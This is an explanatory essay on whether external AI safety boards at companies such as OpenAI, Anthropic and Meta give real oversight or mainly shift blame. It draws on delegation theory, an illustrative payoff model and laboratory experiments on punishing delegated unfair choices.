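# External AI Safety Boards: Real Oversight or a Way to Shift Blame

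## What external safety boards are and the two purposes they can serve

An external safety board is a standing body of people from outside a company's management who review, or sometimes decide, questions about the safety of the company's products. Technology companies have set up such bodies since the mid-2010s, under names such as council, committee, trust and panel. Their powers vary widely. Some give opinions that the company is free to ignore, while one, at the AI developer Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's directors. Scholars often use the term "ethics board", which *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines as any "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". That definition also covers committees of ordinary employees, which the word "external" excludes. However, people outside a company's management can still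 depend on the company for their seat, fee and information.

An external safety board can restrain a company by stopping or changing what its managers want to do. It can also protect the company by giving the public somebody else to blame when things go wrong.

Suppose a company has built an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. The managers know that a wrong answer about a dose could kill someone, so they ask five outside doctors and engineers to review the product before launch. The five read the test results and raise some worries, but the product ships on schedule. A few months later, a user follows its advice and dies of an overdose. The managers ordered the release, but the company can now truthfully say that independent experts reviewed the assistant, and reporters will question those experts as well as the chief executive. Whether the review was real oversight or a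 way to shift blame depends on whether the experts had any chance of stopping the release, which people outside the company usually cannot see.

### The forms a board can take

How independent a board is from a company depends on who appoints its members, who pays them, who can remove them, and to whom they owe legal duties. The common types of board combine these arrangements differently.

An **advisory council** is a group of outsiders, most of them with careers elsewhere, whom the company invites to give opinions. Its members may be very independent, but the council itself is weak because the company writes its terms and can close it at will, as Google did about a week after announcing its council.

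A **committee of the company's own directors** is much closer to the company. Directors have legal authority over the managers and a legal duty to the company, so they are outsiders only in the sense that they do not run it from day to day. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an example. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes it as an independent board committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to delay a release. Its members are directors of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026 by becoming a director of that nonprofit, as he explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). A director is less of an outsider than a professor on an advisory council, but can usually do more.

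In a **trust that elects directors**, the outsiders hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some or most of the company's directors, who then oversee the managers. The outsiders do not review products, so they influence any one product only through the directors they choose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main example among AI companies.

A **case-review board** works more like a court of appeal. Meta's Oversight Board reviews disputes over individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when a user appeals or Meta refers the case. According to the Oversight Board (2024), Meta must carry out the board's rulings on cases unless doing so could break the law, but the board's recommendations on the company's general rules are advisory. The charter Facebook completed in September 2019 let the board overrule Mark Zuckerberg on content, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg*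 (2019).

A **hired auditor** is a firm or research organisation contracted to examine something specific and report what it finds. Its staff don't work for the company being audited, but that company normally chooses the auditor, pays it and decides what it may look at. Some auditors are engaged only for a limited time. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with four outside organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its own team as six people working for four months. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches that team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

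Auditing is about to become more common. Six large companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and each has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. President Trump summarized the accord as "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but that would more fairly describe a separate plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which want to found an industry-run standards body. Its model is FINRA, the body through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The three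 companies intend to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would be external to each member company, but the members would own it collectively.

A **statutory agency** is the furthest removed from the company. A legislature creates it, the company has no say over its staff or budget, and its orders have the force of law. The United States has no such agency with general power over advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

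One company may have several of these bodies, some more independent of it than others. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter of protest, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group (which consists of OpenAI staff) and the Mission Advisory Council, on the ground that all three are responsible for overseeing safety. When that many bodies share a responsibility, an outsider will struggle to tell which of them could have prevented a particular decision.

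The table covers the main bodies at issue and gives, in brackets, the date of the latest evidence for each one's status. For the Oversight Board, that evidence is a statement on elections from its co-chairs (2026).

| Body | Founder | Year | Advisory or binding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health review panel | DeepMind | 2016 | Advisory | Closed (2018) |
| AI ethics board | Axon, a maker of police equipment | 2018 | Advisory | Collapsed; new council followed (2022) |
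| Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Google | 2019 | Advisory | Closed (2019) |
| Oversight Board | Meta, then Facebook | 2019 | Binding on cases, advisory on policy | Active (October 2026) |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | 2023 | Binding on who sits on the board | Active (October 2026) |
| Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI | 2024 | Binding; can delay a release | Active (October 2026) |
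| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI | 2025 | Advisory | Active (October 2025) |
| Embedded assessors | OpenAI | 2026 | Advisory | Pilot under way (November 2026) |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Six AI companies | 2026 | Advisory | Due by 31 December (December 2026) |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | None yet | Not settled | Planned (September 2026) |

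Some advisory councils are easily mistaken for safety boards but have no oversight role. On 27 August 2025 Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, whose eleven members include a former US senator, Roy Blunt, and a former deputy director of the CIA, David S. Cohen. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* says the council will help the company identify and develop "high-impact applications" for government. New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government* notes that the announcement came a month after a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, though it also mentions some work on standards for responsible use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* describes the council as a way to secure Anthropic's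 place in a lucrative market, which seems about right. Nobody asked the council to restrain the company, so it is not evidence of strong oversight at Anthropic, and it would be odd to criticize it for failing to stop anything.

### Delegation, cause, blame and liability

To delegate is to hand all or part of a decision to someone else. Economists and political scientists call the party that delegates the principal and the party that decides on its behalf the agent. The principal can overrule or replace the agent. For example, when a shareholder leaves the running of a firm to a manager, the shareholder is the principal and the manager is the agent. Safety boards fit this scheme awkwardly because the usual worry is that an agent will stray from what the principal wants, but a safety board that never strays from what the managers want is useful only to the managers.

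How much a company delegates depends on whether the board gives advice or makes binding decisions. A company can decline advice, so when it asks for advice it delegates some of the judgment but keeps the decision. It must carry out a binding decision, but how well that obligation can be enforced depends on its legal basis. If the basis is a contract, a company that refuses to comply will typically have to pay compensation, but the board cannot force it to do what it promised. Rights attached to a class of shares or written into the company's charter are typically enforceable.

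After an accident, people tend to confuse cause, blame and liability, which can fall on different parties. Here, someone causes a harm if it would not have happened had they acted differently. Blame is a judgement by other people, such as customers, journalists or voters, that someone did wrong and should answer for it. Someone is liable if a court or regulator can make them pay damages or a fine.

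In the case of the medicines assistant, the managers caused the death by releasing the product. If they would have released it whatever the five advisers said, nothing the advisers did or failed to do caused the death. The advisers may still get much of the blame because their names were on the announcement. The company that sold the product would probably still be the first target of a lawsuit, so a company can avoid much of the public blame for an accident and still be fully liable for it.

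### Real power and blame shifting

A board has real power if it can change what the company decides. The evidence is a difference between what managers intended before the board's review and what they did afterwards. Showing this requires a record of their original intention, such as a dated launch plan or a draft policy. The evidence is most convincing when the managers objected to the board's position and then gave way.

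Formal authority is weaker evidence of a board's power. OpenAI's committee has had the authority to delay a release since 2024, but it would be stronger evidence if the committee had imposed a delay on reluctant managers. A long run of approvals is also hard to interpret. The board may be a rubber stamp, or it may have a good deal of power because managers have learnt what it refuses and stopped proposing it.

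Advisers with no vote can also have real power, because they can publish their objections or resign in protest, and the company may change its plans to avoid the embarrassment. A board may also make outcomes worse. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company's other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board's work, which would be a particular problem where the board can do only a quick check.

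Blame shifting means moving blame to another party without moving a matching share of control. Establishing it requires evidence about both. The evidence about blame is whom the company's statements mention after an accident, whom journalists and legislators question, and how people in a survey divide responsibility when they learn that a board was involved. The test for control is the same as the test for real power. If a board could have vetoed a dangerous product but approved it, its members deserve their share of the blame, and no blame has been shifted. Blame shifting need not be deliberate, since managers can set up a council in good faith and find after an accident that much of the public's anger is directed at it.

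One board can serve both purposes. Suppose the company with the medicines assistant drew up a launch plan in January that opened the product to anyone over thirteen. The five advisers object, and one of them threatens to resign and explain why in public. The managers raise the minimum age to eighteen and lose a fifth of the users they had expected. The January plan shows that the board had real power, because it records what the managers intended to do before the advisers objected.

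The same five advisers then review the assistant's advice on doses. They receive the four-hundred-page safety file four days before launch and ask for two more months of testing. The managers release the assistant on the date in the January plan anyway. After the death, the company announces that an independent panel of medical experts had reviewed the product. It leaves out what the panel recommended, and a confidentiality agreement keeps the advisers from correcting the record. Although the panel changed nothing about this decision, a survey finds that four in ten people hold it mainly responsible.

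The panel had the same members and rules both times, so whether it was a real check or a sham has to be judged decision by decision. The first episode also made the second easier for the company, because people had seen the company give way over the age limit and had good reason to believe that a review by this panel could change its decisions.

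## Why a company would hand a decision to outsiders: the theory

Managers have good reasons to keep decisions to themselves, since outsiders know less about the product, take longer and may say no. Political scientists have studied a similar puzzle in government, where elected politicians hand power to central banks, courts and regulators and then have to accept the results. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, give four common reasons for doing this. Politicians may want expertise, relief from writing detailed rules, somebody to take the blame for unpopular policies, or a way to make their promises believable.

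Expertise and saved effort explain little about safety boards, because a company can hire experts and still make every decision itself. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) makes a similar point about governments, which routinely hire consultants when they need analysis. The wish to avoid blame and the wish to make promises believable are better explanations, but they lead to different boards. To avoid blame, a company needs a board that the public will hold responsible, whether or not the board decides anything, but to make its promises believable, it needs a board that it cannot easily overrule.

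### Avoiding blame

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones. He attributes this to voters' negativity bias, which makes them react more strongly to actual or potential losses than to gains. The same bias affects a company's reputation. If the medicines assistant gives a million correct answers about doses, few people will hear of it, while a single death can be national news. But a company also earns money from satisfied customers, so Weaver's claim probably holds less strongly for the company as a whole than for the executive who signs off on a risky release.

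Weaver describes several strategies that follow from this fear of blame. Politicians can keep an awkward question from coming up for decision, which is called agenda limitation. They can pass the buck by getting someone else to decide, or scapegoat by accusing someone else of the failure. They can also jump on the bandwagon by abandoning an unpopular position for a popular one.

The company with the medicines assistant could do all of these things. Its managers could avoid asking the five advisers whether the assistant should discuss doses at all. They could let the advisers choose the minimum age, so that disappointed teenagers complain about the panel. After a death, the managers could blame the panel. If public opinion turned against medical chatbots, they could withdraw theirs and call for regulation.

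Handing off a decision to avoid blame can also serve a good purpose. Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* recommends it as one way out of political stalemate, because members of an unelected commission can reach a deal in private without defending a party's position. Similarly, a company's product and safety teams might accept a compromise from outsiders that neither would accept from the other.

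The political scientist Christopher Hood sorts blame avoidance into three kinds, defined in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) and also described in Times Higher Education's review of his book *The Blame Game*. An agency strategy limits someone's formal responsibility, for instance by delegating. A policy strategy relies on rules or procedures that remove discretion or attract little criticism. A presentational strategy tries to change how people see the problem, through spin, excuses or justifications. For an AI company, setting up a safety board is an agency strategy. Publishing a rule that any model with a certain test score may go on sale is a policy strategy, since managers can later say they followed the rule. Issuing a press release after an accident is a presentational strategy.

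Hood and colleagues point out that agency and policy strategies can deflect blame for a crisis only if they are in place beforehand, while officials can turn to presentation at any time. A company that wants a board to deflect blame for an accident therefore has to set up the board before the accident happens.

Even then, delegating a decision may not protect the person who delegated it from blame. Hood and colleagues studied about 100 days of newspaper coverage of two British exam failures, in Scotland in 2000 and in England in 2002. The English failure was a dispute over altered grade boundaries, and the regrading that followed raised the overall grades of 1,945 students. The chair of the agency that oversaw the exams left on 27 September 2002, but the education secretary, Estelle Morris, also resigned about four weeks later. Based on the two cases, Hood and colleagues questioned whether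 delegation protects ministers from criticism over operational failures. But they studied only two cases, and ministers, unlike chief executives, have a formal duty to answer to a parliament.

Delegation can also hide responsibility for a decision that nobody has yet made. In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, Fiorina (1982) asked why the US Congress creates regulatory agencies when it could write laws for the courts to enforce. One possible answer is that legislators want to avoid the political damage of regulating directly. By giving an agency a broad mandate, they "avoid or at least disguise their responsibility" for what it later decides (quoted in Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012, *Shifting the Blame*). Executives could similarly promise never to release an unsafe product, which nobody would oppose, and leave a board to decide what counts as unsafe. Customers who lose a feature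 they liked would then blame the board, and so might customers who get hurt.

Fiorina surveyed several explanations for creating agencies, found most of them compatible with one another and declined to name this or any other as the main one. He also argued, as Majone recounts, that broad delegation makes the outcome less certain, so cautious legislators should prefer to delegate narrowly. A company has the same problem, because a board with wide discretion might block its most valuable product. Managers who mainly want to avoid blame should therefore prefer to ask their board narrow questions and decide the rest themselves.

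Some companies openly pay outsiders to take the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher found in laboratory experiments that people could escape most of the punishment for an unfair choice by delegating it. They give the example of the McShane Group, which supplied temporary executives to struggling firms. The group advertised that a temporary executive could make the unpopular decisions and leave, so that the permanent successor would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings". Such an executive controls the decisions, whereas a safety board may take the blame without having that control.

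### Making a promise believable

Suppose that in January the medicines company promises to delay any update that fails a test written by outside doctors. In June an update narrowly fails. The company has already paid for the advertising, and a competitor is about to launch. Keeping the promise, which cost very little to make, would now be expensive. Customers could foresee this in January, so they had little reason to believe the promise, even if the managers meant it. The company lacked a credible commitment, which is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or would seriously harm whoever made it.

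Majone argues that the need for credible commitments is probably the main reason governments now delegate to independent bodies. He accepts that politicians also delegate to avoid blame, but thinks this cannot explain why European governments seldom delegated in the past and often did by the 1990s.

His clearest example is public utilities. An investor cannot move a power station, so once it is built, politicians can please voters by forcing prices below its long-run costs. Investors expect this and build too little. Giving an independent regulator control over prices can reassure them. Nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians say they did so because investors could not trust cities to keep their regulations stable.

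AI companies also ask people to make investments that are hard to undo. A hospital might rebuild its records system around the medicines assistant, and a researcher might turn down other jobs because the company says it will put safety first. Both have to worry about what the company will do once they are committed, and about who will run it, since a new chief executive may drop a predecessor's policy. Majone describes the same weakness in democracies, where one legislature cannot bind the next. Companies, however, can bind their future managers through contracts, charters and special classes of shares.

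An advisory board cannot make a promise credible if the managers can overrule the board without consequence. In June they will compare the profit from releasing the update with the embarrassment of breaking their word. If the profit is larger they will release it, and the board's objection matters only if overruling the board adds to the embarrassment. The same is true if the managers can replace the board's members, because they can appoint people who will give the answer they want, although this takes longer. The threat of a public resignation adds to the embarrassment, so it may be enough to make a small promise credible. But the promise will still fail when the profit from breaking it is largest, which for an AI company may well be when it has its most powerful model ready for release.

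Majone's *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) extends the idea by contrasting agents with trustees. A trustee, which Majone calls "an agent and something more", has broad authority that the principal cannot readily take back. Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe the difference in terms of the zone of discretion, the sum of the powers a principal has handed over minus the sum of the controls it has kept. A trustee's zone is nearly unlimited. A principal that wants to make a credible commitment cannot keep many controls, because it could use each one to go back on its promise.

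One body can be a trustee for some decisions and an agent for others. The European Court of Justice acts as a trustee when it interprets the EU's founding treaty, because its rulings bind the governments that created it. It acts more like an agent when it interprets ordinary EU legislation, because legislators can respond by changing the law. Meta's Oversight Board has a similar split between its rulings on cases and its advice on policy. Thatcher and Stone Sweet admit that nobody has found exactly when an agent becomes a trustee.

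A body that nobody can overrule may serve its own interests. In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, Majone argues that the fiduciary principle, the duty to act for someone else's benefit, should be central to the governance of independent bodies. A company that creates a trustee therefore has to say who the beneficiaries are, and a board that owes its duty to shareholders may decide differently from one that owes it to the public.

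The evidence for the commitment account is mixed. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation that gave powers to the European Commission. If credibility requires freedom from control, lawmakers should have imposed fewer constraints where credibility was their reason for delegating. Franchino generally found the opposite. This may be because a constraint such as a duty to consult doesn't let anyone reverse the Commission's decision. Even so, the result means that counting constraints is a poor way to identify a trustee.

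Central banks raise another difficulty. Thatcher and Stone Sweet cite the political scientist McNamara, who noted that Western European governments made their central banks independent in the 1990s, when inflation was already very low. She thinks independence had become the accepted way to run a central bank. AI companies may copy one another's safety boards in the same way, without thinking much about blame or promises.

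### A model of the choice

A small model with invented numbers can show when a company would prefer a board with real power to one without. The company is considering a launch that will earn B = 10, in millions of dollars. With probability p = 0.2, the product will cause serious harm. If that happens and the company gets all the blame, it will lose H = 40 through cancelled contracts, departing customers and so on. H includes only the company's loss from being blamed, which may be much less than the harm to the victims.

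If the company decides alone, it earns 10 and has a one-in-five chance of losing 40. The expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the launch is worth B − pH = 10 − 8 = 2.

Now suppose the company sets up a board that cannot stop the launch but absorbs a share s = 0.3 of any blame. The company's expected loss falls to 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and the launch is worth B − (1 − s)pH = 10 − 5.6 = 4.4, even though the product is as dangerous as before.

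A board with a veto stops half of the harmful launches. It also makes mistakes, and stops a share f of the harmless ones. Assume that it absorbs the same 30% of the blame for any harm it fails to prevent. There are three possible outcomes:

- The product is harmless and the board lets it through. The probability is 0.8 × (1 − f), and the company earns 10, which adds 8 − 8f to the expected value.
- The product is harmful and the board lets it through. The probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The company earns 10 but loses 0.7 × 40 = 28 to blame, for a net loss of 18, which adds −1.8.
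- The board stops the launch, and the company neither earns nor loses anything.

The total is 8 − 8f − 1.8 = 6.2 − 8f. If the board never blocks a harmless product, f is zero, and a board with a veto is worth 6.2 to the company, compared with 4.4 for a powerless board. The two are equal when 6.2 − 8f = 4.4, or f = 0.225. The company therefore prefers the powerless board if it expects a board with a veto to block more than 22.5% of harmless launches.

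The result depends heavily on how the public reacts to powerless boards. If people see that the board had no power and give the company no relief, a powerless board is worth 2, the same as no board. The company then prefers the veto as long as 6.2 − 8f is at least 2, so the threshold rises to f = 0.525. This means the company accepts a board that blocks up to about half of its harmless products. The table shows this result and the effects of some other changes, each made separately.

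| Change to the model | No board | Powerless board | Board with a veto | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4.4 | 6.2 − 8f | 0.225 |
| Powerless board absorbs no blame | 2 | 2 | 6.2 − 8f | 0.525 |
| Neither board absorbs blame | 2 | 2 | 5 − 8f | 0.375 |
| Being bound by a veto earns trust worth 1 | 2 | 4.4 | 7.2 − 8f | 0.35 |
| Company also pays damages of 20 for harm | −2 | 0.4 | 4.2 − 8f | 0.475 |
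| Full blame costs 60 | −2 | 1.6 | 4.8 − 8f | 0.4 |

The basic model omits the main benefit in the commitment account, the trust a company earns by binding itself. If a veto attracts customers or staff worth 1 to the company, the threshold rises to 0.35. Damages also make the veto more attractive, because a board cannot absorb them.

More worryingly, the last two rows show that a board that only absorbs blame can lead a company to release a product it would otherwise have considered too risky. Without a board, the launch has a negative expected value and the company would cancel it, but adding a powerless board makes the value positive, so the company goes ahead.

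A powerless board can also leave the company worse off than having no board. If the board's objections became public and raised the blame by a quarter, the launch would be worth only 10 − 1.25 × 8 = 0. A company that wants a board to reduce its blame therefore has a good reason to keep the board's advice confidential.

The model leaves out other factors that are harder to put into numbers. Real boards often improve a product or delay it for a few weeks, and some managers care about the victims as well as the blame. The model also assumes that managers will obey a veto, though they can gain 10 by finding a way around one that blocks a product they believe is harmless.

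### Four tests that separate the two accounts

Managers seldom explain in public why they set up a board, and they may have more than one reason. Four kinds of evidence can help outsiders work out whether a board is there to take blame or to make a promise credible.

The questions a company refers to its board can indicate its motive. Managers who want to shift blame will refer questions that are sure to anger somebody but matter little to profits. They will keep decisions about launch dates and major products to themselves, or consult the board too late for its answer to matter. Managers who want to make a credible promise will refer the decisions on which they are most likely to give in to temptation. They will also fix the rule for referrals in advance, or let the board choose its own cases.

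Majone describes how governments kept this kind of control over competition authorities that were supposed to be independent. France's authority could not open an investigation on its own initiative. Under a 1989 Spanish law, the economics minister did not have to tell the Competition Tribunal about mergers the minister had approved. A board in that position could have excellent members and complete freedom of opinion and still never see the most important cases.

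A company's response when its board says no is evidence of why it set up the board. A company that wants to make a promise credible will comply even when that hurts its business, while one that wants cover will overrule the board, or change the product slightly and ask again. A refusal that does the company no harm is poor evidence either way. An open override shows everyone who made the final decision, so managers who want cover will usually try to prevent refusals by choosing agreeable members or easy questions.

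A board can be overridden once and still have power. The German Cartel Office opposed a merger between Daimler-Benz and the aerospace company MBB, but the economics minister approved it. Majone calls the case rather exceptional and still considers the office stronger than any other competition authority in Europe.

**Who can change the board's members and rules?** A company that wants to bind itself will give up the power to dismiss members, cut the budget, rewrite the charter or close the board, while a company that wants to shift blame has no reason to. Outsiders can often check this in published documents, and political scientists use similar rules to score the formal independence of public agencies.

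Formal rules can understate or overstate how independent a body is. The German Cartel Office became far more independent than its legal position implied, according to Thatcher and Stone Sweet. Britain's National Rivers Authority was formally separate from the government's environment department, but Majone reports that its first head resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's own constituency. A body can also lose credibility gradually while its powers stay the same. Majone (2000) saw this happening to the European Commission as it became more political, and proposed giving more power to independent agencies.

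After a harm, a company that uses its board for cover will say that independent experts reviewed the product, and leave out what they recommended. A company that set up its board to make a promise credible has more reason to publish the board's decision and explain how its managers responded, because people need both to judge whether it kept the promise. However, what the company says means little without evidence about who had control. Publicity before any harm fits both accounts, since people have to know about the board either to trust the company's promise or to blame the board.

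The answers may also change over time. British governments set up competition authorities largely as a symbol to reassure business and expected them to be unimportant, but Thatcher and Stone Sweet report that the authorities gained considerable power. A company that sets up a board to deflect blame may likewise end up with one it cannot control, for instance if a respected member threatens to resign.

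### Why a scandal does not settle the question

Companies often set up a board soon after a scandal, when they have a stronger reason to bind themselves. After a death, customers no longer believe the medicines company's ordinary promises, so it may have to give up some control to win them back. Its managers have also just learnt how much blame can hurt them, and may want someone else to share it next time. Because a scandal strengthens both motives, the timing doesn't prove that the board is there for show, though critics tend to take it that way.

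The model leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a scandal makes the public angrier about any future harm, so that the cost of full blame rises from 40 to 60. A powerless board then reduces the company's expected blame by 0.3 × 0.2 × 60 = 3.6, up from 2.4. The company will also let a board with a veto block as many as 40% of harmless launches, rather than 22.5%, so both kinds of board have become more valuable to it.

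Thatcher and Stone Sweet found the same ambiguity in government. After scandals and other pressures, some elected officials concluded that direct control over policy, "or at least appearing to have it", no longer helped them. When an official announces a new body, it may be hard to tell whether the official has given up control or only appears to have done so.

An agency strategy has to be in place before the crisis, so a new board can hardly take the blame for decisions made before it existed, although announcing the board may still distract people from those decisions. Better evidence of whether the oversight is real comes a year or two later, when reporters have moved on and the medicines company has a profitable update that its board wants to delay. The managers will have to wait if they gave up the power to overrule the board while they were under pressure, but otherwise they can release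 the update anyway.

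## Experiments on whether delegating a decision shifts blame

A board can shield a company only if people blame the company less because the board exists. Fiorina's account of why legislators delegate depends on voters reacting this way, as does the illustrative model, in which a powerless board absorbs 30% of the blame. Economists and political scientists have tested whether delegating a decision shifts blame in laboratory games, where volunteers can punish strangers for dividing money unfairly, and in surveys about government failures. There seems to be no experiment on a safety board at an AI company, so the evidence is indirect.

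### Punishing a delegated choice

Bartling and Fischbacher put students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four and gave each group 20 points, worth three Swiss francs each, to divide. The first player could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for the first and second players and 1 point each for the other two, the receivers. The first player could instead delegate the choice to the second player, who then had to pick one of the splits. The first two players always earned the same amount as each other, so both had the same incentive to choose the unfair split.

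One receiver, picked at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players, in any combination. Before learning what had happened, both receivers stated what they would do in every possible situation. This let Bartling and Fischbacher compare how the same person responded to a direct choice and to a delegated one. They treated the deductions as a measure of how responsible the receivers held each player.

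The main version had 144 participants. When the first player chose the unfair split directly, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from that player. When the first player delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 1.31 points from the first player and 3.96 from the second. Delegating therefore reduced the first player's punishment by about 69%, although receivers were left with one point either way. Individual receivers differed widely in how they punished. When the first player chose unfairly without delegating, 29 of 71 receivers took all seven points from that player, while 19 punished nobody.

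The first players seem to have expected this. Only 17% of them delegated in a version without punishment, compared with 56% when receivers could punish. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. However, players who delegated gave up control over the outcome, and 60% of the delegates chose the fair split. The delegate is therefore more like a board whose decisions are binding than a powerless one.

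Bartling and Fischbacher also ran three variations on the game. The table shows how many points receivers took, on average, after an unfair split.

| Version | From a first player who chose it directly | From a first player who delegated | From the delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player can delegate only to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | None to punish |
| First player can only be fair or delegate | Not possible | 1.53 | 2.85 |
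| Ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 |

The die was a computer program that chose the unfair split 40% of the time, as often as the human delegates did. Delegating to the die was therefore as risky for the receivers as delegating to a person, but it reduced the first player's punishment by only 36%. Much of the benefit of delegating seems to come from giving people someone else to blame.

In the third version, delegating was the first player's least fair option. The receivers took fewer points from the delegate than in the main version. They took more from the first player, but this increase was not statistically significant.

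The ten-round version tested whether receivers would learn to see through the tactic, and they did not. The pattern of punishment stayed stable, while the first players delegated more as they gained experience, in 53% of cases over the first five rounds and 66% over the last five. But the groups changed every round, so nobody could get a reputation for hiding behind delegates, whereas a company that repeatedly blamed its board could.

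Receivers also paid more attention to the result than to the risk the first player had taken. When the delegate chose the fair split, receivers took only 0.24 points from the first player, about the same as the 0.19 they took when the first player chose it directly. People who react like this would blame a company for relying on a careless board only after a product hurt someone.

### Each player's share of responsibility

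To explain the pattern, Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility. It starts with an observer's estimate of how likely the unfair split is before anyone moves. Players become responsible by making that split more likely, and each player's share of the responsibility is their share of the total increase. The measure assigns no responsibility to chance, so a player who gambles on a die is responsible for any increase the gamble causes. If the unfair split doesn't happen, nobody is responsible for it.

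In the main version, about 17% of first players chose the unfair split directly, 56% delegated, and 40% of the delegates chose unfairly. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is therefore 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.394.

Suppose the first player delegates. The probability is now 0.40, an increase of 0.006. If the delegate then chooses the unfair split, it rises from 0.40 to 1, an increase of 0.60. The first player's share of the responsibility is 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.60), or about 1%, and the delegate's share is about 99%. (With unrounded rates, the first player's share is just under 2%.)

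The first player's share is so small because delegates were about as fair as the first players. Delegating to someone similar hardly changes the likely outcome, so by this measure the person who delegates bears little responsibility.

The responsibility measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment across the one-shot versions of the game, compared with 21% for a measure based only on how unequal the outcome was, 29% for one based on how unkind each player's intentions were, and 37% for a combination of those two. But the responsibility measure underestimates how much receivers punish people who delegate. After a delegated unfair choice, receivers took 5.27 points from the two players, and 1.31 of those points, or 25%, came from the first player. The measure predicts only one or two percent.

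This measure also gives different results when managers can pick an agreeable board, which the first players could not do. Suppose delegates choose the unfair split 90% of the time and everything else stays the same. The initial probability of the unfair split is 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.90 = 0.674. Delegating raises it by 0.226, to 0.90, and the delegate's choice adds the remaining 0.10. The first player's share of the responsibility is then 0.226 ÷ 0.326, or about 69%. By this measure, managers who fill a board with people they expect to say yes keep most of the responsibility for what it approves.

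If the delegate can only choose badly, the first player's share rises to 100%. The initial probability of a bad outcome is then 0.17 + 0.56 = 0.73, and delegating raises it by 0.27 to 1. The delegate can't raise it further, so the first player's share is 0.27 ÷ 0.27 and the delegate's is zero. If the public judged companies this way, a board with no power would take no blame.

### Intermediaries with no power

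People do not judge this way. Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman changed the game so that a delegate could not choose a fair split. The first player could split $20 equally or choose one of two unfair splits, both of which gave $9 each to the first two players, $2 to one receiver and nothing to the other. Delegating ruled out the equal split, so the second player could decide only which receiver got the $2.

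The rules made it obvious that a first player who delegated wanted an unfair result. Receivers still punished first players less for delegating than for choosing an unfair split themselves. They also punished the second player more when the first player delegated, although the second player could not have prevented the unfairness. In another version, the second player only pressed a button that made a computer choose between the two unfair splits. Receivers then did not punish the second player significantly more, but delegating was still the most profitable choice for the first player.

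Having a trivial choice therefore seems enough to attract blame. For example, a company might let its advisers choose the wording of a warning label while keeping the decision on whether to sell the product. If people react as they did in this game, they could partly blame the advisers for the sale.

The second players underestimated how much they would be blamed, which Oexl suggests may help explain why people agree to act as intermediaries. The same mistake might also lead some respected experts to join boards that have little power. The game gave less support to the idea that people delegate to avoid blame. First players chose an unfair split themselves about as often as they delegated, and those who expected delegation to reduce their punishment were not significantly more likely to delegate. Oexl concludes that handing a harmful act to someone else might "feel wrong".

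An intermediary can reduce punishment even with nothing to decide. In the main game in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), the first player could either divide $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to divide it to an intermediary, who could not refuse. If the price was $10, the intermediary had to keep all the money to cover it, and the poorer player got nothing. A fourth player, who lost nothing by punishing, could then reduce the first player's earnings.

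The 64 participants took an average of $5.22 from a first player who kept the $10, and $4.30 from one who got the same $10 by selling the game. That is a reduction of about 18%, much smaller than the 69% in Zurich. Of the 64 participants, 28 never punished keeping the money more harshly than selling the game.

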